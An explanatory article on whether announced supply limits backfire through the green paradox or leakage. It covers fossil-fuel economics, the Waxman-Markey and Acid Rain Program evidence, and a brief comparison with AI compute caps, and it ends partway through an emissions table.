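# The Green Paradox and Leakage: Two Objections to Supply Limits, for Fossil Fuels and for AI

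## The two objections and the ideas behind them

Governments that want less of a harmful product can limit how much of it anyone produces. Such limits face two objections, most often in debates over coal, oil and gas. The first is that producers will rush to sell before an announced limit takes effect, so the harm grows in the meantime. This is a version of the green paradox, the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn's name for climate policies that speed up the burning of fuel (*Public policies against global warming*, 2008). The second, called leakage, is that when some producers hold back, the price rises and their competitors sell more, so production moves elsewhere and hardly falls.

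If either effect were large enough, a limit would be useless or harmful. But we can't tell from logic alone whether either is that large. How much producers hurry, and how much of the lost supply their competitors replace, depends on costs, prices and expectations that differ between markets.

### Limits on supply and policies on demand

A supply-side limit restricts the production of a good, as a ban on new coal mines does. A demand-side policy restricts or taxes its use, as a fuel economy standard for cars or a carbon tax on fuel does. *Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest 2022) points out that climate policy has worked mostly on demand. The difference matters for everything below because a demand-side policy lowers the price that producers receive, while a supply-side limit raises it.

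Supply-side limits are less common. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank, has built a worldwide database of them, and its 2026 analysis, *Drawing the Line and Holding It*, lists 58 restrictions on fossil fuel production in force across 25 countries and 27 states, provinces and regions. Belize, France and Costa Rica restrict new exploration or licensing. Bulgaria and Uruguay restrict fracking, and Norway has protected the waters around the Lofoten Islands since 2001. The number of restrictions grew sharply from the 2010s but has dipped in the last two years, which IISD attributes largely to repeals under the second Trump administration. In all, governments have rolled back 15 restrictions. Most of those still in force stop new projects but don't limit existing output.

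### Why an owner might hurry

The green paradox starts from the choice every oil field owner faces between selling a barrel now and selling it later. The owner earns the price of the barrel minus the cost of extracting it. Economists call this margin the resource rent, and it exists because the stock of oil is finite. Sinn put the average cost of producing a barrel of crude oil in 2006 at about $10 and the average price at about $65, which leaves a rent of about $55.

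Suppose the owner can earn 5 percent a year on money in the bank. Selling the barrel today brings in $55 in rent, which grows to $57.75 in a year. Keeping it makes sense only if next year's rent is at least $57.75, so the price has to reach $67.75. If owners expect a higher price, they hold back and today's price rises, and if they expect a lower one, they sell and today's price falls. The market settles where the rent grows at the rate of interest. Van der Ploeg and Withagen (2015), in *Global Warming and the Green Paradox*, trace this condition to the economist Harold Hotelling's work of 1931.

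If a government announces a policy that will cut next year's price by $5, a barrel left in the ground will earn $52.75 next year, while a barrel sold today still earns $55 plus interest. Owners therefore sell more now, which lowers today's price, and people burn more oil this year than they would have without the announcement.

The idea behind the green paradox predates the name. *High Does Nothing and Rising Is Worse* (Sinclair, 1992) found that, under simple conditions, a constant rate of tax on energy use takes money from resource owners but does not change the timing of extraction. The tax slows extraction only if owners expect the rate to fall. *Too Much Oil* (Gerlagh, 2010) quotes Sinclair's line that the key decision for owners of oil wells is "not so much how much to produce as when to extract it."

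Sinn turned this into a general warning about climate policy. His rule, stated most simply in *The Green Paradox* (Sinn 2015), is that a policy's effect on the timing of extraction depends on how its "price wedge" changes over time, after discounting at the rate of interest. The wedge is the amount by which the policy would lower the price producers receive if they did not change their plans. Suppose the wedge is $10 this year and interest is again 5 percent. If the wedge will be $10.50 next year, owners lose equally whenever they sell and have no reason to change their plans. If it will be $12, they sell sooner, and if it will still be $10, they wait. A high tax that stays constant can therefore slow extraction, while a low tax that rises steeply can speed it up.

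This is a problem for climate policy, since most governments plan to start gently and tighten later. Sinn applied the point to nearly all the usual measures, including home insulation, lighter cars, wind power, biofuels and nuclear energy, because they all lower future demand for fossil fuel. He compared the owners to a farmer who brings in the harvest during a drizzle because he expects a downpour.

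The argument requires owners to believe the announcement and to be able to pump faster, which takes wells and equipment. It also requires a sizeable resource rent, which Ritter and Schopf (2013), in *Unilateral Climate Policy*, call a precondition of the paradox. Without it, an owner barely covers costs and loses little when the future price drops. The rent condition makes the argument more plausible for oil than for coal, which Gerlagh describes as cheap partly because it is not scarce in the way oil and gas are.

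### Weak and strong versions

Faster extraction now does not necessarily increase total damage, so Gerlagh distinguished two forms of the green paradox. The weak form occurs when a policy raises near-term emissions, and the strong form occurs when it raises the total damage from emissions over all time, with future damage discounted to its present value.

An invented example shows how the weak paradox can occur without the strong one. Without any policy, owners emit 10 units of carbon dioxide this decade and 10 in the next. Early emissions do more harm in present-value terms, so each unit now counts as 1 and each later unit as 0.8, for a total damage of 18. A policy that shifts the path to 11 now and 9 later raises the damage to 18.2, so the paradox is both weak and strong. A policy that leads to 11 now and 6 later also raises emissions in the first decade, but it lowers the damage to 15.8,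 so the paradox is only weak.

The main question, then, is whether the policy leaves some fuel in the ground for good. Gerlagh studied three models in which the policy makes clean energy cheaper. The green paradox appears in the simplest model, where the stock of oil is fixed, every barrel costs the same to extract, and clean energy can replace oil perfectly. In the second, extraction gets more expensive as the best fields run out, so cheaper clean energy makes the last and most expensive deposits not worth opening, which works against the strong paradox. In the third, clean energy is only an imperfect replacement for oil, and both versions of the paradox may disappear.

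Sinn assumed that owners would eventually extract everything because the price was far above the cost of extraction. In *The Green Paradox*, a newspaper article, Sinn (2009) put the cost per barrel at $1 to $1.50 for oil from the Arabian Gulf and no more than $15 for Canadian tar sands, when the market price was a little over $60. On those figures, no modest policy will push the price below cost. The argument is fair for Gulf oil but much weaker for coal and expensive new fields, which hold a lot of carbon. Gerlagh puts coal reserves at 500 to 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, against 120 to 250 billion for conventional oil, including expected discoveries.

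Sinn thought the paradox explained why oil in April 2015 cost about as much, after inflation, as it did just before the price jump of May 1979. But many other things happened in the oil market in those 36 years. In *Potential Counter-Productivity of Second-Best Climate Policies*, a generally admiring piece about Sinn, van der Ploeg (2016) complained that the paradox had produced a huge technical literature and too little applied work showing that the effect is large in practice.

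### From taxes to production limits

Sinn aimed his argument at demand-side policies that tighten over time, not at limits on supply. In the 2009 article, he called for environmental policy to turn its attention from demand to supply. He concluded that only binding global agreements on quantities could reliably slow global warming. His preferred tool was a worldwide system of emissions trading, which caps the fuel that consumers may burn and so controls extraction indirectly. But he thought the more radical kind of supply limit, which shuts off part of the stock permanently, was hard to defend. He wanted owners to extract more slowly instead.

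So anyone who cites the green paradox against a production limit has to adapt it first. Part of it carries over easily, because an owner who will lose the right to sell in ten years has an even stronger motive to sell early than one who merely expects a lower price. Sinn called tightening climate policy an "announced expropriation", and a ban on production fits that phrase better than a carbon tax does. His example was Germany, which has less than 2 percent of the world's lignite, a soft brown coal, but by his figure accounted for 17 percent of world extraction. He saw no explanation except the owners' fear that the Green Party would close the mines. A more ordinary explanation is that lignite is heavy for the energy it holds, so power companies burn it close to the mine, and a rich industrial country with lignite under it will dig a lot of it.

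Other parts of the argument do not carry over from carbon taxes to production limits. A future carbon tax lowers the price that every producer expects, whereas a future production limit raises it for everyone still allowed to sell. Producers outside the limit therefore have a reason to save oil for later, and only owners who expect to lose their right to sell have a reason to sell sooner.

The effect also depends on the kind of limit. A ban on new licences gives companies a motive to collect licences before the deadline, particularly if the rule includes grandfathering, an exemption for what already exists. But production starts long after a licence is granted. IISD cites industry data showing that British projects licensed in the last 20 years took an average of nine years to start producing.

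Hoel (2013), in *Supply Side Climate Policy and the Green Paradox*, asked whether removing deposits from use could backfire, and found that it depends on which deposits governments remove. Removing expensive ones causes no green paradox. Owners would have opened these last, so closing them makes fuel scarcer in later decades, and the owners of cheap oil then do better by waiting. If governments remove cheap deposits, Hoel could not rule out a rise in both early and total emissions. These results are theoretical and concern permanent removal rather than a deadline, but they suggest that the limits to worry about are badly chosen ones.

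The expectation of losing an oil field can also slow extraction. A field needs constant spending on exploration and drilling, and an owner who expects to lose it may stop spending. Sinn himself reported a 2000 empirical study by Bohn and Deacon, which found that political risk can slow oil extraction by discouraging this investment, although frequent coups and constitutional changes seemed to speed extraction up. When an expected climate rule makes producers invest less, economists call this a disinvestment effect. An announcement effect is any change in behaviour between the day people hear of a rule and the day it takes effect, and the theory alone does not determine whether that change will speed activity up or slow it down.

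### Leakage

Leakage can occur in any market where some producers accept a limit and others do not, even without an announcement or a finite stock. *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) describes it as increased production from other sources that partially offsets the reduced supply. The producers or countries that accept the limit form the coalition, and the leakage rate is the share of their cut that outsiders replace. At 40 percent leakage, a cut of 100 barrels reduces world production by 60.

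A simple formula gives the rate, and it uses one idea from introductory economics. An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by one percent. Let

- s be the share of the market that belongs to producers outside the coalition,
- E be their elasticity of supply, and
- D be the elasticity of demand, written as a positive number.

The coalition cuts its output, and the price rises by some percentage p. Outsiders then raise their output by E × p percent. Since they hold only a share s of the market, this adds s × E × p percent of total market output. Buyers respond to the higher price as well, and consumption falls by D × p percent. The market has to balance, so the coalition's cut equals the outsiders' increase plus the fall in consumption. The leakage rate is the outsiders' part of that sum, and p cancels out:

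leakage rate = sE / (sE + D)

If a coalition has a tenth of the market, then s = 0.9, and with E = 0.3, sE = 0.27. The table shows the leakage rate for three values of D, and what happens if the coalition grows to half the market.

| Demand elasticity D | Coalition has 10% of the market (s = 0.9) | Coalition has 50% of the market (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 23% |

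In a market of 100 million barrels a day with a demand elasticity (D) of 0.3, a small coalition that cuts one million barrels raises the price by about 1.75 percent. Producers outside the coalition add about 470,000 barrels, so consumption falls by about 530,000.

Leakage reaches 100 percent only if buyers ignore the price (D = 0), and it is zero if outsiders cannot or will not produce more (E = 0). Ordinary cases lie in between, so people who say that someone else will simply sell the oil are unknowingly assuming 100 percent leakage. The formula is limited to small cuts in the supply of a product with a single world price, and it treats outsiders as ordinary competitors, which members of an oil cartel may not be. The elasticities also depend on how long one waits, because new wells take years to drill and drivers take years to replace their cars. Finally, the formula measures leakage in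 barrels, so the effect on emissions will differ if the replacement oil is dirtier or cleaner than the oil it replaces. Prest and colleagues therefore account for emissions intensity separately.

Demand-side policies leak as well. When one group of countries burns less oil, the price falls and everyone else burns more. Van der Ploeg and Withagen call this a "spatial" version of the green paradox, because the fuel is burned in another country rather than in an earlier year. The same algebra applies with the roles swapped, so if c is the share of consumption outside the coalition, the leakage rate is cD / (cD + E). Sinn's most pessimistic claim, that savings by the countries bound by the Kyoto Protocol achieve nothing, is the case where suppliers stick to their plans whatever the price, so that E = 0 and leakage is total. A production limit has no leakage when E = 0, so a cap on output works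 best in the same case where a carbon tax works worst.

Cutting production raises the world price and cutting consumption lowers it, so a coalition that does both together need not move the price much, and outsiders then have little reason to produce or burn more. Holtsmark (2018), in *Supply side climate policy in Norway*, cites 1994 work by Hoel showing that a combined tax on production and consumption is optimal when only some countries cooperate. He also cites Harstad (2012), who argued that a coalition can avoid supply-side leakage completely if it can buy deposits abroad and leave them unused.

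### The same objections applied to AI

A limit on AI would apply to compute, meaning the quantity of calculation that goes into training or running a model and the chips that supply it, or to the training run itself, the weeks or months of work on many chips that produce or improve a model. It would first affect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. The haste objection is that a developer expecting a cap next year will start its biggest run this year. A related worry, called hardware overhang, is that chips will pile up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. The leakage objection is that developers outside the coalition will keep scaling up while its members stand still. AI differs from oil in the reason for haste. An oil owner hurries because a barrel sold today cannot be sold again later, but a training run uses up no finite stock,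 and a developer in a race has reason to hurry whether or not anyone has announced a limit. An announced limit can make things worse only to the extent that developers are not already going as fast as their chips and money allow.

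## The Waxman-Markey climate bill, 2009-2010: did a future cap lower prices at once?

On 26 June 2009, the US House of Representatives passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, known as Waxman-Markey after its two sponsors, by 219 votes to 212. The bill would have cut US greenhouse gas emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below it by 2050. It relied on cap and trade, in which the government sets a ceiling on total emissions, issues permits that add up to the ceiling, and lets companies buy and sell them. This is a demand-side policy, but owners of oil and coal could still expect to sell less in later decades, so the bill is a fair test of whether an announced cap leads them to sell their reserves sooner.

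The bill then spent a year in the Senate, where its chances rose and fell from week to week. Lemoine (2013), in *Green Expectations*, describes how it failed. Supporters needed 60 of the 100 votes to stop the Republicans from blocking it, and there were only 57 Democrats and 2 independents, so they needed at least one Republican. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina joined the Democrat John Kerry and the independent Joseph Lieberman in writing a Senate version with matching targets, which would have capped emissions from power stations from 2013. They planned to unveil it on Monday, 26 April 2010. On the Thursday before, the Democratic leader in the Senate, Harry Reid, announced that he would take up immigration, and the Senate had no time for both. Graham, already angry about a news story that attributed a petrol tax to him, withdrew on Saturday. Kerry and Lieberman published the bill without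 him in May, and in late July Reid admitted that he could not find 60 votes.

### What the simplest model predicts

Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, a working paper, begin with Hotelling's rule that the rent on a barrel grows at the rate of interest. They assume that oil costs nothing to extract, so the whole price is rent, which is not far off for the cheapest Gulf oil. Let

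- S be the stock of oil at the start,
- r be the rate of interest, and
- D be the elasticity of demand, as in the leakage formula.

The price t years from now is then p(t) = p(0) × e^(rt), which is how money grows at interest rate r. Demand falls D times as fast as the price rises, so extraction shrinks at the rate rD:

q(t) = q(0) × e^(−rDt)

Owners eventually sell the whole stock S, because a barrel left in the ground forever earns nothing. Extraction shrinks at the constant rate rD, so it adds up to q(0) / rD over time. Since that total must equal S, extraction in the first year is rD × S.

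Norman and Schlenker set r at 3 percent and D at 0.59, so rD is 1.77 percent. Owners therefore sell 1.77 percent of the stock in the first year and a little less each year after that. If the model starts in 2010, they have sold 50.7 percent by 2050.

Now the government announces in 2010 that, from 2050, extraction must be at least 83 percent below its 2010 level, which limits it to 0.30 percent of the stock per year. Without the law, extraction would have fallen to that level after about 100 years, so the cap binds from 2050 to 2110. Over those 60 years owners would have sold 32.3 percent of the stock, but the cap lets them sell only 18.1 percent. They have to sell the remaining 14.2 percent before or after that period.

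Putting all of it before 2050 would raise extraction in those years by 28 percent. Oil sold in the next century would then be scarcer than oil sold before 2050, even after discounting, so some owners would gain by waiting. The market settles only when extraction in both periods rises by the same proportion. Solving for that proportion gives the following split.

| Period | Share of the stock sold without the cap | Share sold with the cap | Change in percentage points |
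|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2050 | 50.7% | 61.6% | +10.9 |
| 2050 to 2110 | 32.3% | 18.1% | −14.2 |
| After 2110 | 17.0% | 20.3% | +3.3 |

Extraction before 2050 is therefore about 21 percent higher than it would have been, and the price in 2010 is about 28 percent lower. The cap also binds for longer, until about 2121 (2122 in Norman and Schlenker's own figure), because the path starts from a higher level.

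In this model, the cap cannot reduce total emissions, since owners sell every barrel regardless of the law. Most of the displaced oil burns earlier, so the paradox holds in both its weak and strong forms. Both results follow from the assumptions, and Norman and Schlenker present the calculation as a motivating example rather than a projection. The calculation treats the bill as a global cap, though it would have bound only the United States, and ignores the cuts due before 2050. It also leaves out extraction costs, growth in demand and new discoveries, and lets owners raise output overnight, which real oil fields cannot do.

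The assumption that owners sell all their oil matters most. Norman and Schlenker discuss *The End of Oil*, a 2024 paper by the economist Ryan Kellogg, in which demand shrinks to nothing over 75 years. Wells take years to pay back, so companies stop drilling them and leave some oil in the ground. If 15 percent of demand survives, for aviation or petrochemicals for example, companies extract nearly all the oil. A cap's effect on total emissions therefore depends on demand in the 2080s, which we can only guess at and can't determine from 2010 prices.

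### Betting odds and oil prices

Fuel prices can show whether owners and traders reacted at all. To test for this, Norman and Schlenker needed a daily measure of the bill's chances, which they took from Intrade, a betting exchange in Ireland. One of its contracts paid a dollar if the United States established a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010, so a price of 30 cents meant roughly that bettors saw a 30 percent chance. The contract traded from May 2009 to December 2010 and peaked at 57 cents when the House passed the bill.

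They compared its daily changes with those of 24 oil futures, contracts that fix a price today for oil delivered 1 to 24 months later, and adjusted for movements in the American stock market. From 420 trading days of data, they estimated that a rise in the odds from 0 to 100 percent would go with a 3.44 percent fall in oil futures prices. By that estimate, the peak odds of 57 percent would have lowered the price by about 2 percent, or $1.40 on a $70 barrel.

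The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error (a measure of how much it could vary by chance) of 1.87, so plausible values run from a 7 percent fall to a very slight rise. On the 26 days when the odds moved by at least five points, the estimated fall is 7.08 percent and much clearer statistically. But when Norman and Schlenker used all 420 days and let the effect differ on those 26, the estimated fall was only about 4 percent. All of these estimates are far below the model's 28 percent. Some gap is expected, because the bill covered one country and because bettors who gave up on a law in 2010 could still expect one later.

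The pattern across delivery dates makes the result look like a green paradox rather than an ordinary fluctuation in the oil market. A cold winter or a broken pipeline moves today's price a lot and the price for delivery in two years very little. From 1990 to 2022, on average, 95 percent of a daily change in the current price carried over to the one-month contract and only 13 percent to the 24-month contract. A law that changes how much oil owners can sell in 2050 should move all these prices together. Norman and Schlenker found that the response to the bill's odds of passing was, if anything, slightly larger for later delivery. They attribute the gradual increase to the time it takes to drill new wells.

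They also found that price changes of every kind lasted longer while Congress debated the bill, with 58 percent carrying over to the 24-month contract. This is weaker evidence, because persistence was highest from 2010 to 2014 and the bill was dead by mid-2010.

Oil inventories provide a further check. If oil had become cheaper because buyers wanted less of it, inventories should have risen as oil went unsold. If it became cheaper because people expected it to be worth less later, inventories should have fallen, since there was less reason to store it. American crude inventories did fall as the bill's odds of passing rose, by an estimated 4.75 percent for a move from 0 to 100 percent. But the estimate comes from 85 weeks of data, has a standard error of 2.54 percentage points, and weakens when only weeks with big news are included.

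### Could something else explain it?

Oil prices may instead have fallen because traders expected the bill to slow the economy and so lower the demand for oil. In that case, copper should have fallen too, since copper futures follow the stock market as closely as oil futures do. Norman and Schlenker found no clear response in copper, aluminium or steel.

The evidence counts against the reverse explanation, that cheap oil made senators more willing to vote for a climate bill. The biggest changes in the odds mostly followed politicians joining or leaving the coalition after meetings scheduled well in advance, and a long *New Yorker* account of the Senate effort never mentions oil prices. When Norman and Schlenker paired each day's oil price with the next day's odds, the relationship disappeared.

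The quality of the betting data is a more serious worry. On days with any trading, the median volume was 12 contracts. On three successive days in May 2009, the odds fell by 10 points, rose by 20 and fell by 10 again, and it is hard to believe that the bill's real chances did the same. When Norman and Schlenker kept only days with at least 12 trades, the estimated fall in the oil price was 4.09 percent, with a standard error of 3.09, which chance could easily produce. Random errors in the odds would normally shrink the estimated effect, so the true response may be larger than the main estimate, but they also make it harder to be sure that there was any response.

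Norman and Schlenker found that two copies of the Intrade data, one from Lemoine and one from the economist Kyle Meng, were dated a day apart, and they followed Meng's. On the weekend of Graham's walkout, Lemoine dates the drops in the odds to Friday and Saturday, while Norman and Schlenker date them to Saturday and Sunday. If Lemoine's dates are right, oil traders reacted to the news a day late, which would be odd in such a busy market.

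Two court cases provide evidence that doesn't rely on the betting data. On 24 June 2015, a Dutch court surprised nearly everyone by ordering the government to cut emissions faster, in a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda. Oil futures fell 0.55 to 0.9 percent more than would be expected from the stock market's movements. On 6 December 2006, newspapers reported that Justice Anthony Kennedy, the swing vote on the US Supreme Court, seemed to favour the states suing to make the government regulate carbon dioxide from cars. Oil futures fell about 0.5 percent.

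Each result rests on one day's price change, and oil often moves by half a percent for no identifiable reason. The Netherlands also burns too little oil to affect the world price, so the fall on the day of the Dutch ruling has to reflect an expectation that other countries would follow. Norman and Schlenker calculate that the fall matches their main estimate if the ruling raised the chance of limits on the scale of Waxman-Markey elsewhere by 12 to 20 percentage points, which is a very large change to attribute to one Dutch judgment.

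Finally, Norman and Schlenker compared monthly oil prices with newspaper coverage of climate policy from 1981 to 2019. Oil prices were about 0.8 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in coverage of international negotiations. Coverage of renewable energy policy had no clear effect, although in an earlier version of the paper, from May 2024, it raised oil prices significantly. Because that result changed between drafts, it should not count for much.

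### Coal and the weekend of the walkout

Lemoine studied a single event, Graham's walkout, instead of daily odds from the betting market. He distrusted the odds because so few people traded in that market and because bettors might look at fuel prices before placing their bets. The walkout surprised even Graham's co-sponsors and happened while fuel markets were closed. If the prospect of a carbon cap had been holding coal prices down, they should have jumped when trading resumed on Monday.

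Lemoine compared coal futures on that Monday with their usual movements over the surrounding 60 and 200 trading days. In the 2013 version, the price rose by $1.30 per short ton (about 900 kilograms). He concluded that the expected cap had acted like a subsidy of at least $0.60 per ton of carbon dioxide for burning coal. He called this a lower bound because, even before that weekend, the bill was not certain to pass, so its collapse removed only part of the effect.

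Coal is less scarce than oil. Lemoine cites reserves worth 112 years of production for coal and 54 for oil. Instead of a fixed stock, his model, like one of Gerlagh's, therefore assumes mining costs that rise as the easy seams run out. If a future tax will reduce later mining, companies gain less by saving the easy seams, so they mine more of them now, even though total extraction falls.

American power stations can also switch between coal and natural gas, which emits less, so an expected tax could either raise or lower emissions before it starts. In Lemoine's model, it can lower them only if it also reduces the early use of gas. Gas futures would then have moved in the opposite direction to coal futures, but they barely moved. He concluded that the Senate bill raised emissions while it was under discussion, but would have lowered them after 2013 and in total if it had passed. This is a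 weak green paradox without a strong one. The bill failed, so the later cuts never happened.

*Green Expectations* (Lemoine 2017), the published article, estimates the extra emissions up to April 2010 at over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide. That is less than one day of US emissions, which total more than 5 billion tons a year.

Norman and Schlenker object that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico was unfolding in the same week, which makes it hard to separate the two events' effects on prices. This is a good objection for oil, since the spill threatened offshore drilling, but a weaker one for Appalachian coal. An offshore spill would most obviously affect the coal price by changing the price of natural gas, and gas futures were nearly flat that Monday.

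The size of the jump is a bigger problem. Coal of this kind sold for roughly $60 a short ton at the time, so a $1.30 rise is about 2 percent. Over the same few days, the odds of a bill in 2010 fell from about 30 percent to 22 percent. In Norman and Schlenker's own test on coal, the largest estimate was a 5.5 percent fall in price if the odds went from 0 to 100 percent, and the estimate for all days was 1 percent and indistinguishable from zero. Even by the largest estimate, an eight-point drop in the odds should have raised the coal price by less than half a percent. Lemoine warned against reading the contract prices as exact probabilities, and the walkout may have changed expectations for later years as well. Still, the two studies agree on the direction of the effect but differ widely on its size, and some of the rise that Monday may have had nothing to do with Graham.

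### Does a lower price mean more extraction?

A lower price leads people to burn more oil. Norman and Schlenker calculated how much more, rather than measuring it, by multiplying the 3.44 percent fall in price by a demand elasticity of 0.6 from an earlier study. They estimated that world oil consumption would have been 2 percent higher if the bill had passed. An earlier version of their paper gave 2 to 4 percent, and the upper end is about what a 7 percent fall in price would imply.

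The elasticity of 0.6 describes buyers who have had years to adjust. Because the price was only briefly lower during the debate, Norman and Schlenker used a short-run elasticity of 0.26 from the same study for that period. With that elasticity, the estimated increase in consumption from the bill's passage is 0.9 percent in the first year or so, less than half of the headline number. They estimate that the debate added 8 to 10 million tonnes of oil consumption in all, about as much as the world uses in a day.

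People can at first burn more oil only by drawing down storage, because new wells take time and companies rarely change the flow from existing ones. American companies held roughly 350 million barrels of crude at the time, so a 4.75 percent drop is about 17 million barrels, enough to supply a 2 percent rise in world consumption for about ten days. Lasting growth in consumption would need more drilling, and the price data cannot show whether that happened. Lemoine also attributes the coal response to storage rather than mining, because coal became worth keeping once the bill collapsed, and the stockpiling pushed up its price.

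Barnett (2019), in *Measuring the Impact of Climate Policy Risk*, examined production directly. He listed climate policy events, marked each by whether it made future action more or less likely, and compared the resulting index with oil output and prices. Between 1996 and 2017, world oil output rose and prices fell after events that made strict policy more likely. This supplies the missing evidence on production, but Barnett labelled the paper preliminary and incomplete, and the result depends on which events he chose and how he marked them. Records of fuel use and emissions after an announcement, such as those from the US Acid Rain Program, provide a more direct test.

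*The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Kanzig and colleagues, 2026) points the other way. It builds an index of uncertainty about American climate policy, which has reached record levels as successive governments reversed each other's rules. It finds that greater uncertainty lowers output and emissions, raises commodity prices, and reduces investment most at companies more exposed to climate change. But uncertainty is not the same as an expected cap. Graham's walkout in the spring of 2010 made a cap less likely and also left companies less sure of what would replace it.

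## The US Acid Rain Program, 1990-1995: did emissions rise before the cap?

The Waxman-Markey bill never became law, so nobody could observe what mines and power stations would have done while they waited for its cap. Two decades earlier, Congress had passed a cap on sulphur dioxide, the gas from burning coal that causes acid rain, and that cap did take effect. President George H. W. Bush proposed it in June 1989 and signed it on 15 November 1990 as part of the Clean Air Act Amendments. It began to bind on 1 January 1995, just over four years after he signed it.

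The Acid Rain Program was a cap-and-trade system, as Waxman-Markey would have been. Companies needed one permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and could save spare permits for later years. Phase I began in 1995. It covered 263 generating units at 110 mostly coal-burning plants in 21 eastern and midwestern states, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *What is the cause of the large decrease in electric utility emissions*. Phase II added nearly all other plants from 2000. The final cap is 8.95 million tons a year, which EPA's *Program Basics* (2019) puts at about half of the power sector's emissions in 1980.

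The government allocated permits according to the fuel each unit had burned in 1985-87 (Ellerman and Dubroeucq 2004, *Sources of Emission Reductions*). Those years had already passed when Bush announced the plan, so no company could get a larger allocation by burning more coal before 1995. That removed one possible motive for burning coal early, but not the one the green paradox describes.

In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (2012), Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf used the four-year gap for what they called the first empirical test of the paradox. Their follow-up, *Going Full Circle* (2013), explained why coal suits such a test better than oil. Only about 2 percent of the coal sold in the United States crossed a border, and power plants bought more than 90 percent of it, so a rule for American power plants could move the price. Oil trades on one world market, so there are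 no unaffected buyers to compare with the affected ones.

### What mine owners stood to lose

Suppose a permit to emit a ton (2,000 pounds) of sulphur dioxide costs $150, about its price in 2000. A plant burning coal that emits 5 pounds per million Btu (British thermal units; a million is roughly the heat in 40 kilograms of coal) would pay 37.5 cents per million Btu for permits. With coal that emits 1 pound, it would pay 7.5 cents. From 1995, the dirtier coal would therefore have to sell for 30 cents less than the cleaner coal to compete, in a market where the average price was about $1.70.

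In the extraction model, coal owners who expect to earn less after 1995 sell more coal before then. Coal becomes cheaper, so power plants burn more of it. High-sulphur coal falls most in price because its owners have the most to lose, and plants may switch to it before the cap takes effect. Sulphur dioxide emissions then rise because plants burn more coal and because that coal contains more sulphur.

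The prediction is firmer for high-sulphur coal than for coal in general. The law badly threatened some mines but not coal as a whole, because plants could meet the cap by buying cleaner coal. Owners of low-sulphur mines could expect better sales after 1995, so they had a reason to wait. According to the Energy Information Administration's *The Effects of Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments*, sales of low-to-medium sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana rose by 78 million tons between 1990 and 1995, and sales of similar coal from central Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains rose by another 25 million. Sales of higher-sulphur coal from northern Appalachia and the Illinois basin fell by 69 million tons.

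### The price fell

Power plants of 50 megawatts or more had to report each month the price, origin, and heat, ash and sulphur content of the coal they received, and whether they had bought it under a long-term contract or on the spot market. Di Maria and colleagues studied spot prices because contract prices follow the market slowly. They used almost 20,000 monthly observations from 367 plants between 1986 and 1994, and adjusted for the quality and origin of the coal, transport costs, mining productivity and the price of natural gas.

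After these adjustments, coal cost about 14 cents less per million Btu in 1990-92 than in 1987-89, a fall of 9 percent. The discount for each extra unit of sulphur also grew, from 3.6 cents before the law to 5 cents afterwards, an increase of 40 percent.

Di Maria and colleagues call this strong evidence for the paradox's effect on prices. The evidence that prices fell is strong, but the evidence that the announcement caused the fall is weaker. The test compares earlier years with later ones, so any other nationwide cause of cheaper coal that the adjustments missed would look like an effect of the law. The result also depends on which years are compared. The comparison counts all of 1990 as "after", though Bush signed the law in mid-November, and it leaves out 1993 and 1994, when prices recovered. Di Maria and colleagues suggest that a seven-month miners' strike in 1993 caused the recovery.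 If we instead average the four full years between the signing and the cap, the fall is about 6 cents, or 4 percent.

The growing sulphur discount is harder to explain by a general slump, because it is the price gap between dirtier and cleaner coal in the same market. The discount grew by 40 percent, but that was 1.4 cents per unit of sulphur, less than 1 percent of the price of the coal. This gave plants little reason to seek out dirtier fuel.

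Investors evidently thought the law would hurt mines. Kahn and Knittel (2003), in *The Impact of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, studied share prices around June 1989, when Bush proposed the law. Shares in coal mining companies fell, while shares in 35 companies that owned affected power plants rose.

### Plants burned little more coal, and cleaner coal

To test whether cheaper coal led to more burning, Di Maria and colleagues compared Phase I plants with plants that the cap did not yet cover. They argued that the comparison plants could not profit from cheap, dirty coal because they already had to meet earlier federal limits on sulphur dioxide. If the two groups' coal purchases moved together before the law and diverged afterwards, the law would be the likely cause.

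A comparison with plants nationwide failed this check because the groups had started to diverge before 1990. Almost all Phase I plants were east of the Mississippi, far from the cheap low-sulphur coal of the West. Di Maria and colleagues therefore kept only the states that had Phase I plants, which left 288 plants.

Relative to other plants and to 1986, Phase I plants bought 1 percent less coal (measured by heat content) in 1991, 3 percent more in 1992, 7 percent less in 1993 and 9 percent less in 1994. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. But the standard errors are about 6 percentage points, so the test would miss a small increase. If plants burn 0.3 percent more coal for every 1 percent fall in its price, a 9 percent price fall would raise coal use by less than 3 percent, which is too small to detect in these data.

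The comparison plants could also buy the cheaper coal. Their federal limits applied to emissions per unit of heat, not to the amount of coal burned, so both groups might have burned more, and comparing them would then show no difference. Di Maria and colleagues looked for a jump in the comparison plants' coal purchases between 1989 and 1991 and did not find one.

Some plants did burn more coal. Phase I plants that bought over 40 percent of their coal on the spot market increased their purchases by roughly 8 to 13 percent relative to the comparison plants. The causation could partly run the other way, since a plant that needs extra coal in a busy year will probably buy it on the spot market. Di Maria and colleagues got similar results when they counted only plants that relied on the spot market in every year, which makes that explanation less likely. But their equation has no separate term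 for plants outside Phase I that bought mostly on the spot market, and those plants may have increased their purchases too.

Phase I plants did not shift to dirtier coal before the cap. From 1991, the spot coal they bought contained about 0.15 to 0.2 pounds less sulphur per million Btu, relative to the comparison plants, against an average of 3.2 pounds. All deliveries, including those under contract, were clearly cleaner from 1993. Plants were preparing for the cap years before it took effect, perhaps by trying out different fuels.

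Sulphur dioxide emissions fell before the cap and fell much more when it began, according to the Energy Information Administration's totals (in millions of tons). The first row includes 174 units that companies added to Phase I under the program's rules.

| | 1985 | 1990 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
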